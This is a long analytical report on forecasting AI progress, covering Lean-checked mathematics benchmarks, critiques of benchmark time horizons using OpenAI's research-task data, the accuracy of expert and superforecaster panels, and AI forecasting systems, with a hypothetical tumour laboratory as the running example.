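Models have to write their proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. This lets the benchmark include conjectures that call for a general proof. Earlier tests such as HorizonMath require an object that a computer can verify, like a graph or an algorithm, which excludes most open problems. With Lean, however, a model may find a correct argument and fail to formalise it, so the score may understate its mathematical ability.

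GPT-6 Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took about 15 hours each. The four other models solved none of the problems. Astra also disproved a conjecture from 1931, but that solution didn't count because it cost $405. The whole run cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solved problem.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made more attempts with Astra, many of them with larger budgets. It solved one of the original two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. It also solved three more problems at least once, including the one from 1931. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining 63 problems all failed. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. As with METR's software tasks, repeated attempts at a problem mostly had the same outcome, so a group can't expect to raise a 3% success rate to a high one by paying for more attempts.

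### Naam's case against benchmark horizons

AI companies have also begun to publish how often their agents complete real tasks from their own researchers' work. Naam uses these data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that benchmark horizons are badly misleading. He estimates that the 80% success horizon on real research tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons that forecasters infer from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

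His main source is the November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. Among tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

We can check Naam's figure by fitting METR's S-curve to these percentages. If each group of tasks counts as its geometric midpoint, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the curve gives these horizons:

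| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure at 80% agrees with Naam's, though partly by luck. He adjusted OpenAI's numbers upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and the curve does not include that adjustment. The curve also has to extend far below two hours to reach 80%, where rounding in the published percentages can move the result by about four minutes either way. The whole rise since March is about four minutes, so the doubling time of 19 months is very uncertain.

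Progress looks slow at an 80% success rate, as Naam says, but at 50% the time horizon on real tasks doubled about every five months, close to the 131-day doubling time in METR's January trend since 2023. The horizon on real tasks is still far shorter than the horizon on METR's tasks. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's new tasks is 40 hours, it is about 18 times the 2.2 hours that the curve gives for OpenAI's research.

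The Google figure can't show whether the gap is growing, because Google published data for only one period.

Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers to a field, and an expert in it may be up to ten times as fast. Naam accepts this but notes that his gaps are larger than tenfold. If the full tenfold correction applied, horizons on OpenAI's tasks would be about three times shorter than the benchmark implies, instead of 33 times. Nobody has timed newcomers on OpenAI's tasks, so the right correction is unknown.

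The choice of tasks can bias the data in either direction. Researchers may give agents harder work as models improve, which would hide some of the progress. They may also learn which tasks suit the agents, which would exaggerate the progress. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warns that part of the increase may come from such changes.

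A horizon also combines very different kinds of work into a single figure. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve its models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication and 58% for analysis between August and October. The analysis figure would be more useful to the tumour laboratory than any average, though OpenAI's analyses concern AI models, not patients.

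Finally, a model can be valuable without finishing tasks on its own. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These are hypothetical answers from employees of the company that sells the agents, but they suggest that the agents are useful despite a 16-minute horizon.

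Naam's evidence therefore supports starting forecasts about real work from a much lower level, but it gives less support to the claim that progress in real work is slow. A university group might also get less help from agents than OpenAI's staff, because the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, which would be about $530,000 over 220 working days.

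### Why higher scores may save little time

**Unclear goals.** Benchmark tasks come with a definition of success, whereas researchers often have to work one out. Abouzaid and colleagues restricted First Proof to proofs because they had no concrete way to test whether AI can pose interesting conjectures or invent useful definitions. One organiser told Moskowitz that a colleague had used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months, and that one of them was really good. OpenAI's staff told the company that agents lack judgement about which research is worth doing.

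**Costly checking.** Suppose a task takes a person $T$ hours, a model succeeds with probability $p$, and checking its work takes $c$ hours. If the person has to start again after each failure, the expected time saved is

$$T - \big[c + (1-p)T\big] = pT - c$$

Suppose an analysis takes the laboratory's analyst eight hours by hand, and checking the model's version takes her three. At a success rate of 23%, using the model adds an average of 70 minutes to her work. At 46%, it saves her about 40 minutes on average, and at 90% it saves over four hours. The model saves time only once $p$ exceeds $c/T$, which is 38% here. A benchmark score can therefore double without saving anyone time, while a later gain of the same size can save hours. The formula assumes that she notices every error and can't reuse anything from a failed attempt.

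First Proof gives an idea of how much expert time checking takes when mistakes are subtle. If all thirty referees worked on both days of the June meeting, they spent about one and a half person-days on each solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced its solutions for about $12 each. The AI systems made checking harder because they tended to write out the routine steps in detail and pass quickly over the difficult ones. Some cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result.

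An AI coding agent can run a test, read the error and try again within a minute. If an experiment needs five days in an incubator, a laboratory can run it at most 73 times a year with one setup, so the model and its users have far fewer chances to learn what works.

Someone still has to handle the samples in an experiment, and good advice doesn't guarantee good technique. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a physical laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. They found no significant difference between the two groups on the main outcome.

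The trial doesn't rule out a useful effect. If half the unaided novices succeed at a task, a trial of this size with two equal groups would miss an improvement of 15 percentage points about half the time. The models are also more than a year old, and a trained technician may use their advice differently from a novice.

Progress on physical tasks may be slower too. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that the time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubles every 20 months. Driving is very different from cell culture, but it is one of the few physical tasks with a measured trend.

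**The slowest step.** If a share $f$ of a project's time goes on work that AI makes $s$ times as fast, the project as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose the tumour laboratory spends three months of a year-long project on reading, analysis and writing, and nine on collecting samples and running experiments. An AI model that makes the first part ten times as fast shortens the project from 12 months to 9.3. Even if the model did that part instantly, the project would still take nine months. OpenAI expects a similar limit in its own research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Tasks that are hard to automate could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time.

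The formula assumes that the work stays the same. If better analysis showed that the laboratory could skip a third of its experiments, the saving might be larger than an estimate based only on faster analysis.

### Why mathematics moved first

Mathematics avoids most of these obstacles. A conjecture specifies exactly what must be proved. A model needs no samples or equipment, and it can try many arguments in a day. Once the proof is in Lean, checking it takes almost no human time, so $c$ in the formula above is close to zero and a model can be useful even with a low success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom could therefore run 172 failed attempts without asking a referee to read any of them.

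AI has already changed how mathematicians work. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the increase may come from authors who had already been using AI but had not disclosed it.

Open problems have also been solved faster than the September benchmark suggested. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, or 25%, less than two months after Astra's score of 3%. The two figures aren't comparable as scores, because the later one includes every solution by anyone, with or without AI and on any budget. Many came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI, which claims results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it tried (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). But a mathematician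 who had planned to spend 2027 on one of the 17 would care that it was solved, whatever the budget, and a forecast based only on the 3% would not have prepared her for that.

The gap between test scores and research results can therefore close within months when a problem is precisely stated and a computer can check the answer. Some problems in other sciences meet these conditions, such as finding a faster algorithm for a known calculation. Most of the tumour laboratory's work has no equivalent of Lean, so its statistician would still have to check the results even if the model improved.

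In mathematics, too, some of the slow work remains. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but someone still has to explain the idea behind it. Bloom has written informal accounts of Astra's five solutions and calls them placeholders until human experts write proper papers.

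## Forecasts by experts and superforecasters

Expert elicitation means collecting probability forecasts from people by a structured procedure. It can cover things that nobody has measured yet or that have no trend to extrapolate. In 2025, for example, AI had solved too few open mathematical problems to show a trend. So far, panels have mostly underestimated AI, although one group of enthusiasts forecast the benchmark scores for 2025 fairly well.

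### How a panel produces a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. For the panel's 339 experts, it recruited highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at the leading AI companies, because it wanted people whom policymakers would be likely to consult (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About 60 superforecasters, who are people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions, as does a sample of the American public. Most of LEAP's superforecasters came in the top 2% in one year of a geopolitics tournament, which didn't test their knowledge of AI.

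The organisers then write each question and its resolution criteria. One LEAP question asks for the probability that AI will solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. People have solved one of these seven famous mathematical problems. AI counts as having "substantially assisted" if five specialists would agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognises the solution, and its rules require a wait of at least two years after publication.

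Dan Mayland, who also worked on LEAP, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the two-year rule almost settles the question for 2027, because someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. He put the probability at 2%, while the median expert said 10%. Many experts probably forecast when AI would find a proof, without allowing for the time the Clay Institute would take to accept it.

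Respondents also see a recent value of the quantity they are forecasting, which can determine their answer. Mayland started his forecast for driverless taxis from their share of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024, which was 0.27%, and assumed it would double every year. This gives 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. A starting value twice as high would have doubled both forecasts. He then did a pre-mortem, imagining that the forecast had failed and working out why. For example, an accident might lead to stricter rules, or Tesla might turn many existing cars into driverless taxis at once.

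For quantities, LEAP asks for three percentiles. A forecaster's 25th percentile is the value that she thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and the 50th and 75th work the same way. When the institute asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the median expert's 25th percentile was 9% and the 50th was 18%. A standard penalty for a percentile forecast $q$ at level $\tau$, when the outcome is $y$, is

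$$\ell_\tau(q, y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \geq q \\ (1-\tau)(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

A forecaster whose 75th percentile for the best TumourBench score is 80% receives a penalty of 7.5 if the score turns out to be 90% and 2.5 if it turns out to be 70%. An underestimate is penalised three times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so she does best by naming a value that she thinks the outcome has only a 25% chance of exceeding. The Brier score is sufficient for yes-or-no questions.

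The organisers usually combine the answers by taking the median, so that a few extreme forecasts don't move the result, but the median doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium problem by 2030, while a quarter of the experts said 10% or less and another quarter said 50% or more. Across all the LEAP questions that asked for percentiles, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation to disagreement between forecasters and 49% to each forecaster's own uncertainty.

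### When respondents answer a different question

One LEAP question went wrong because of its wording. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, then estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but respondents had been asked how panellists would vote.

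Let $p$ be a respondent's own probability of rapid progress, $a$ the share of the panel that she expects to choose "rapid" if it happens, and $b$ the share that she expects to choose it if it doesn't. The vote share she should expect is

$$pa + (1-p)\,b$$

A respondent who trusts the panel completely ($a$ = 100%, $b$ = 0) and gives rapid progress a 23% chance will answer 23%. A respondent who gives it a 5% chance, but expects 80% of the panel to vote for "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, will also answer 23%. Readers can't distinguish these two respondents from the published average. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, the second respondent should say 23%, the vote share she expects on average, but under absolute error she should say 20%, the vote share in the far more likely case.

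Critics raised the problem on a forum in November 2025, and the institute corrected its report. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, and others probably had too. The question asked for the expected vote because a forecast of "rapid progress" can be scored only if someone decides in 2030 whether it happened, and the panel was supposed to decide. Also asking for each respondent's own probability would have kept the question scorable and shown what respondents believed.

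The critics also objected to the scenario descriptions. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, so anyone who expected less than that had no suitable option.

Wording has an even larger effect in the surveys of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that researchers in the latest round saw a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. The two dates should be close, because an occupation consists of tasks, but they are 56 years apart. That gap is almost three times the 19 years by which the first date has moved since 2016.

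A question can also measure something other than what the reader cares about. LEAP's experts predicted that about 30% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030, up from 3% in 2022. Papers are classified by their abstracts, and some respondents gave low forecasts because they expected AI to be so widely used that abstracts would no longer mention it.

### A tournament that ended before ChatGPT

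From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. The tournament offered incentives for both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

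The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
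| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If the benchmark figures are probabilities of scoring at least that high, a calibrated group should average about 50% over many such questions. Both groups averaged well below that. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' probability has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' has a score of 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

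The experts' better results on AI may not mean that they understood AI better. Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters in climate technology, where progress turned out to be slow. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters forecast $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. A general tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field would explain both results. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

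Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. But individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either of two simple rules, "no change" and "trend continues". The median forecast of all participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals. It may have beaten "no change", though the evidence is weak, and it did not beat "trend continues".

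The simple rules had an advantage in this tournament because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and a forecast of "no change" is hard to improve on for those. That forecast would have done badly on the AI benchmarks. This group didn't show that people can improve on a trend when forecasting AI, but the result doesn't rule it out.

The median improves accuracy by cancelling individual errors, but it can't cancel an error that everyone shares. The effect is easiest to calculate for the average, which behaves similarly. If each of $n$ forecasters makes an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average has standard deviation

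$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

The average of 100 forecasts is ten times as accurate as one person's forecast if the forecasters' errors are independent, but only 1.4 times as accurate if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding another thousand people would make almost no difference. If a whole panel overlooked the importance of reasoning models, for example, taking the median of their forecasts would not correct the error.

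These forecasts, made just before ChatGPT appeared, were also for two to three years ahead, so they cover the far end of the period a research group plans for. A survey with a one-year deadline gave better results.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people gave the website AI Digest their forecasts of AI progress during the year. It recruited most of them through X and its own newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The tournament's participants and LEAP's experts were much more sceptical.

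| Benchmark | Best score at end of 2024 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Forecast gain as share of actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |

The errors go in both directions, which suggests that this group didn't share the tournament's bias. The group was about as accurate as Pimpale and colleagues' formula, applied to almost the same date, on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and far more accurate on RE-Bench. Some respondents had argued that developers would train models heavily for such tasks and that reasoning models would be good at them. The formula's data reflected neither of these factors.

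When forecasting Cybench scores, some respondents reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extrapolating from earlier scores. Others expected developers to withhold high scores because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny.

The revenue forecast was the furthest off. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Forecasts of what AI would enable people to do were also sometimes too low. OpenAI raised its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high. Respondents had given this a 30% chance, partly because they doubted that models would give non-experts much help.

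People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. In the tournament, short-term accuracy was similarly almost uncorrelated with views on the risks of the next century. A laboratory choosing an adviser for its 2028 budget therefore learns little about that adviser's likely accuracy from their opinions about the distant future.

Even a good result one year may be a weak guide to a forecaster's accuracy the next. Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 participants, but the time-horizon forecast she made in January 2026 looked too low within weeks.

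### LEAP's forecasts for science

LEAP's second survey was about AI in science. From 18 August to 15 September 2025, the institute collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The Millennium problems were part of this survey, while FrontierMath and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro came up in others. Reality has already overtaken several of the forecasts:

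| Question | Median expert | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 | About 94% in September 2026 (corrected set) |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| AI helps solve a Millennium problem | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | OpenAI announced a proof in September 2026, which is disputed |

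On FrontierMath, 23% of experts had a median forecast of a score of at least 90% by 2030. The public's median forecast was 50%. Comparing these forecasts with scores on the corrected problems is slightly unfair to all the forecasters, because they forecast scores on the original problems, before Epoch corrected the faulty ones.

The forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro proved too low sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the median forecast for 2030 almost immediately. But a reader's comment under the post points out that there were only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and the four best earlier models had each solved one. Those earlier models had not all solved the same one, so together they had already solved three. A 95% interval around five out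 of 15 runs from about 15% to 58%. The question also resolves to the best score, so one lucky run can settle it, and respondents should have allowed for that.

The Millennium question for 2027 will almost certainly resolve "no", because the Clay Institute's two-year rule prevents it from recognising OpenAI's proof by the end of that year, even if the proof is correct. An expert who gave 10% because she thought AI incapable of such work will then get an excellent Brier score of 0.01. One who foresaw a proof in 2026 and gave 60%, but forgot the rule, will get a much worse 0.36. Anyone who uses these scores to judge which expert understood AI better will therefore choose the wrong one.

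The forecasters' written reasons are more informative here than their scores. Experts with low forecasts often argued that Millennium problems need new concepts and that models could only apply known techniques. Several forecasters noted that models solved fewer than 10% of FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, but Tier 4 was saturated within about a year. By the summer of 2026, models had also settled open questions outside any benchmark. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that in May an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry about how often the same distance can occur between points. In July, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. By August, it was possible to see that some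 of the experts' reasons no longer held, years before the question resolves.

Forecasters who gave high probabilities often relied on a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Mayland treated this as the most important evidence and gave a 40% probability for 2030, double the panel's median. He wondered whether many of the other forecasters had seen the statement.

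LEAP's forecasts about medicine are lower, and they may hold up better. The median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 1.6% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2027 and 5% in 2030. One respondent noted that approval takes a median of more than ten years and that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have entered the last phase of trials. A better model in 2026 can't change sales in 2027 by much. Similarly, a forecast of when patients will benefit from the tumour laboratory's research is less sensitive to AI progress than a forecast of how the laboratory will analyse its data.

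### What AI researchers expected of mathematics

AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group in December 2024. It invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and after removing people invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses. The median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

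If any long-standing open problem counts, AI met that forecast about 28 years early. If only a Millennium problem counts, whether the forecast has already failed depends on the disputed proof. Either way, the median looks far too late, because in 2026 models solved problems that specialists had worked on for decades.

This survey would also have misled a laboratory that read it when it came out, because its answers were out of date. Portfolio notes that they were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. They predate most of the progress on FrontierMath. The sample also probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. Those researchers would have known more about unreleased models, though they might also have been too optimistic about their own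 work.

### Too slow, or too optimistic?

After comparing 18 months of forecasts with the results in October 2026, Todd concludes that almost everyone expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though slightly. He suggests reading "in six months" from a company leader as "in six to 18 months".

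Todd took part in LEAP himself and forecast a top FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but the best score was already about 40% a year earlier. He also cites forecasts outside mathematics. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached that in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and they had $100 billion by July. But forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

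*2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly review of public forecasts, comes to the opposite conclusion, that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. By a count of its verdicts, nine of the 12 predictions it evaluates were overestimates. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Others predicted that a model would solve a Millennium problem, or that one company's agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. One person expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, but the best score was 37.2%.

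Both conclusions can be right because the predictions come from different people. The review covers predictions that people chose to make in public, and it acknowledges that those who expect impressive results are more likely to make them. LEAP's organisers ask everyone on the panel, including people who would never have posted a forecast. Suppose 1,000 people forecast next year's TumourBench score. Their forecasts are normally distributed with a mean of 35% and a standard deviation of 12 points, and the actual score is 50%. The average forecast is 15 points too low. But if only the 100 most optimistic people post their forecasts, the public average is 56%, which is 6 points too high.

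The questions also differ. Most of Todd's comparisons involve a reported number, such as a benchmark score or revenue. Several of the failed public predictions required AI to transform work across the economy, and a model can gain 40 points on a benchmark without replacing any workers. A laboratory might therefore expect a panel's forecasts of benchmark scores to be too low, but bold predictions that AI will replace data analysts to be exaggerated.

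That division isn't perfect, because forecasters underestimated revenue, which reflects real use. One of the boldest public predictions also did well. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with predicting the breakthroughs in mathematics in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies, called that forecast "pure fantasy". Yet Marcus had correctly predicted that no system would solve more than four tasks on an agreed list by the end of 2025, so a single correct or incorrect forecast is weak evidence of who will be right next time.

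Todd's comparison has its own selection problem, because he chose the forecasts after seeing the results, and several came from questions he had answered himself. The misses also aren't independent, since faster progress in reasoning can raise scores in both mathematics and programming. They are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be, though the tournament's results from 2022 show the same pattern.

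### Why forecasters were too low

Outdated starting values explain part of the error. The AI Digest told respondents that the three companies' annualised revenue was $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year, the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies 3.4-fold growth from the outdated value. The same growth from the correct value would have given about $22 billion and closed 40% of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was almost fivefold. Some respondents also used an outdated starting value for SWE-bench Verified, 55%, although o3 had already reached 71.7%.

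LEAP had a similar problem with work hours. Respondents saw that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, but a later version of the source puts the figure for November 2024 at about 4.1%. Their median forecast for 2030 was 18%, nine times the value they saw. They would have forecast about 37% if they had applied the same multiple to the revised value, but still 18% if they had estimated the 2030 share directly. Nobody can tell afterwards which method they used, so correcting the starting value doesn't show what they would have forecast.

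A second cause is treating scores as linear when they follow an S-curve. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. Measuring progress in log-odds avoids this mistake.

Forecasters also doubted that faster progress would last. In early 2025 they could extrapolate either the slow trend from before 2024 or the faster one since, and Todd often forecast the midpoint. On the ECI, where the two rates were about 8 and 15 points a year, the midpoint is 11.5 points a year, which falls 7 points short over two years if the fast trend continues. The midpoint was a defensible choice, since nobody could know from a few months of data which trend would continue, but putting a narrow interval around it is a mistake. A forecaster who thinks both trends equally likely should expect a two-year gain of either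 about 16 points or about 30, and her interval should include both.

Finally, people tend to judge how hard a task is for a model by how hard it is for them. This intuition appeared in the reasons for low forecasts on Cybench and the Millennium problems. Mayland tries to correct for it, because some tasks that are hard for people have long been easy for computers, and vice versa. The intuition has some value, since models still fail at much of what researchers do, but on benchmarks it has been less accurate than extrapolating the trend.

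These causes don't justify adding a fixed amount to every panel's forecast. The AI Digest's respondents already expected rapid progress, and a correction based on the tournament would have made their SWE-bench forecast worse. Todd reports that his own forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his mistakes at the end of 2025. Other forecasters may do the same, in which case last year's correction would be too large.

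### When to trust a panel

A panel deserves more trust than a trend line if it has forecast more accurately on questions like the user's. For the tumour laboratory, these would be questions about results and access within two years, with forecasts recorded before anyone knew the answers. If the panel's Brier score is better than the trend's by 0.05 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, it would take about 125 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Ten benchmarks that all rise when a new model comes out provide much less information than ten independent questions.

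The panel's intervals can be tested with relatively few questions. If they are well calibrated, about a quarter of outcomes should exceed the 75th percentile, or about five out of 20 independent questions. Ten or more would occur only 1.4% of the time and would indicate that the panel's forecasts were too low. The track record should also include the panel's median forecast on every question, because a few members of any large group will have done well by luck.

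No panel has such a record yet. The tournament had 38 resolved questions, but only some were about AI, and its median forecast didn't beat the trend. The AI Digest's respondents did well on five benchmarks in a single year. LEAP surveys the same people every month and plans to continue until 2028, so it could build the best record of the three. However, many of its questions are about 2030 or 2040 and won't resolve in time to help a group with a three-year grant.

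Until then, the tumour laboratory has good reason to start from the trend when forecasting a benchmark score, and then ask what the panel knows that the trend leaves out. The panel is more useful for questions with no trend, such as whether a hospital will allow a model on patient data. Even there, the experts' written reasons may help more than their median forecast. If most experts expect a refusal because of one privacy rule, the laboratory can watch that rule and revise its forecast if the rule changes.

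## AI systems as forecasters

A forecast from a team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. The startup FutureSearch offers an AI forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. At that price, the tumour laboratory could afford forecasts for every step of its work each month. On general questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. There is much less evidence that they can forecast progress in science or in AI.

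### From a question to a probability

An AI forecaster is one or more language models in a harness designed for forecasting. Suppose the best TumourBench score is 50% and the laboratory asks whether any model will reach 80% by 30 June 2028. A typical system would work roughly like this:

1. It splits the question into smaller ones, such as how fast scores have risen, and writes search queries for each.
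2. It retrieves pages and discards those that are irrelevant or out of date.
3. It looks for a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened. If 12 of 20 comparable benchmarks went from 50% to 80% in 18 months, the base rate is 60%.
4. Several models, or several runs of one model, adjust the base rate for the details of the case. They might answer 55%, 60%, 70%, 75% and 80%.
5. Another model reads the reasoning behind these answers and gives a final probability, perhaps 70%.

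Metaculus' *FutureEval*, which describes the forecasting platform's bot tournaments, reports that most developers of winning bots correct for past miscalibration and cap their probabilities so that no answer is too close to 0 or 100%. Winners used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. Metaculus estimates that a good harness is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying model, but it can't make a weak model competitive.

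The main advantage of these systems is the amount of research they can do. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI startup Preseen, estimates that a model does in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He also says the systems can't open some web pages that people can, and are sometimes too confident or misapply probability.

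### ForecastBench and the market price

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench has dataset questions, which are built from templates, and market questions, which come from forecasting platforms. On market questions, entrants see a recent platform price, which is roughly the crowd's probability. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions by May, and in July a system from the British startup Cassi also ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions.

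The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy but don't rule out a modest lead for either side.

The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and the AI systems answered different questions later. The ranking therefore depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute agrees that its own extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

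*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines how much entrants add to the market price. The scores below use the Brier Index, $100(1-\sqrt{B})$, where $B$ is a Brier score that ForecastBench has adjusted for difficulty. Higher scores are better.

| Forecast on market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 50 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
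| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price entrants saw, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
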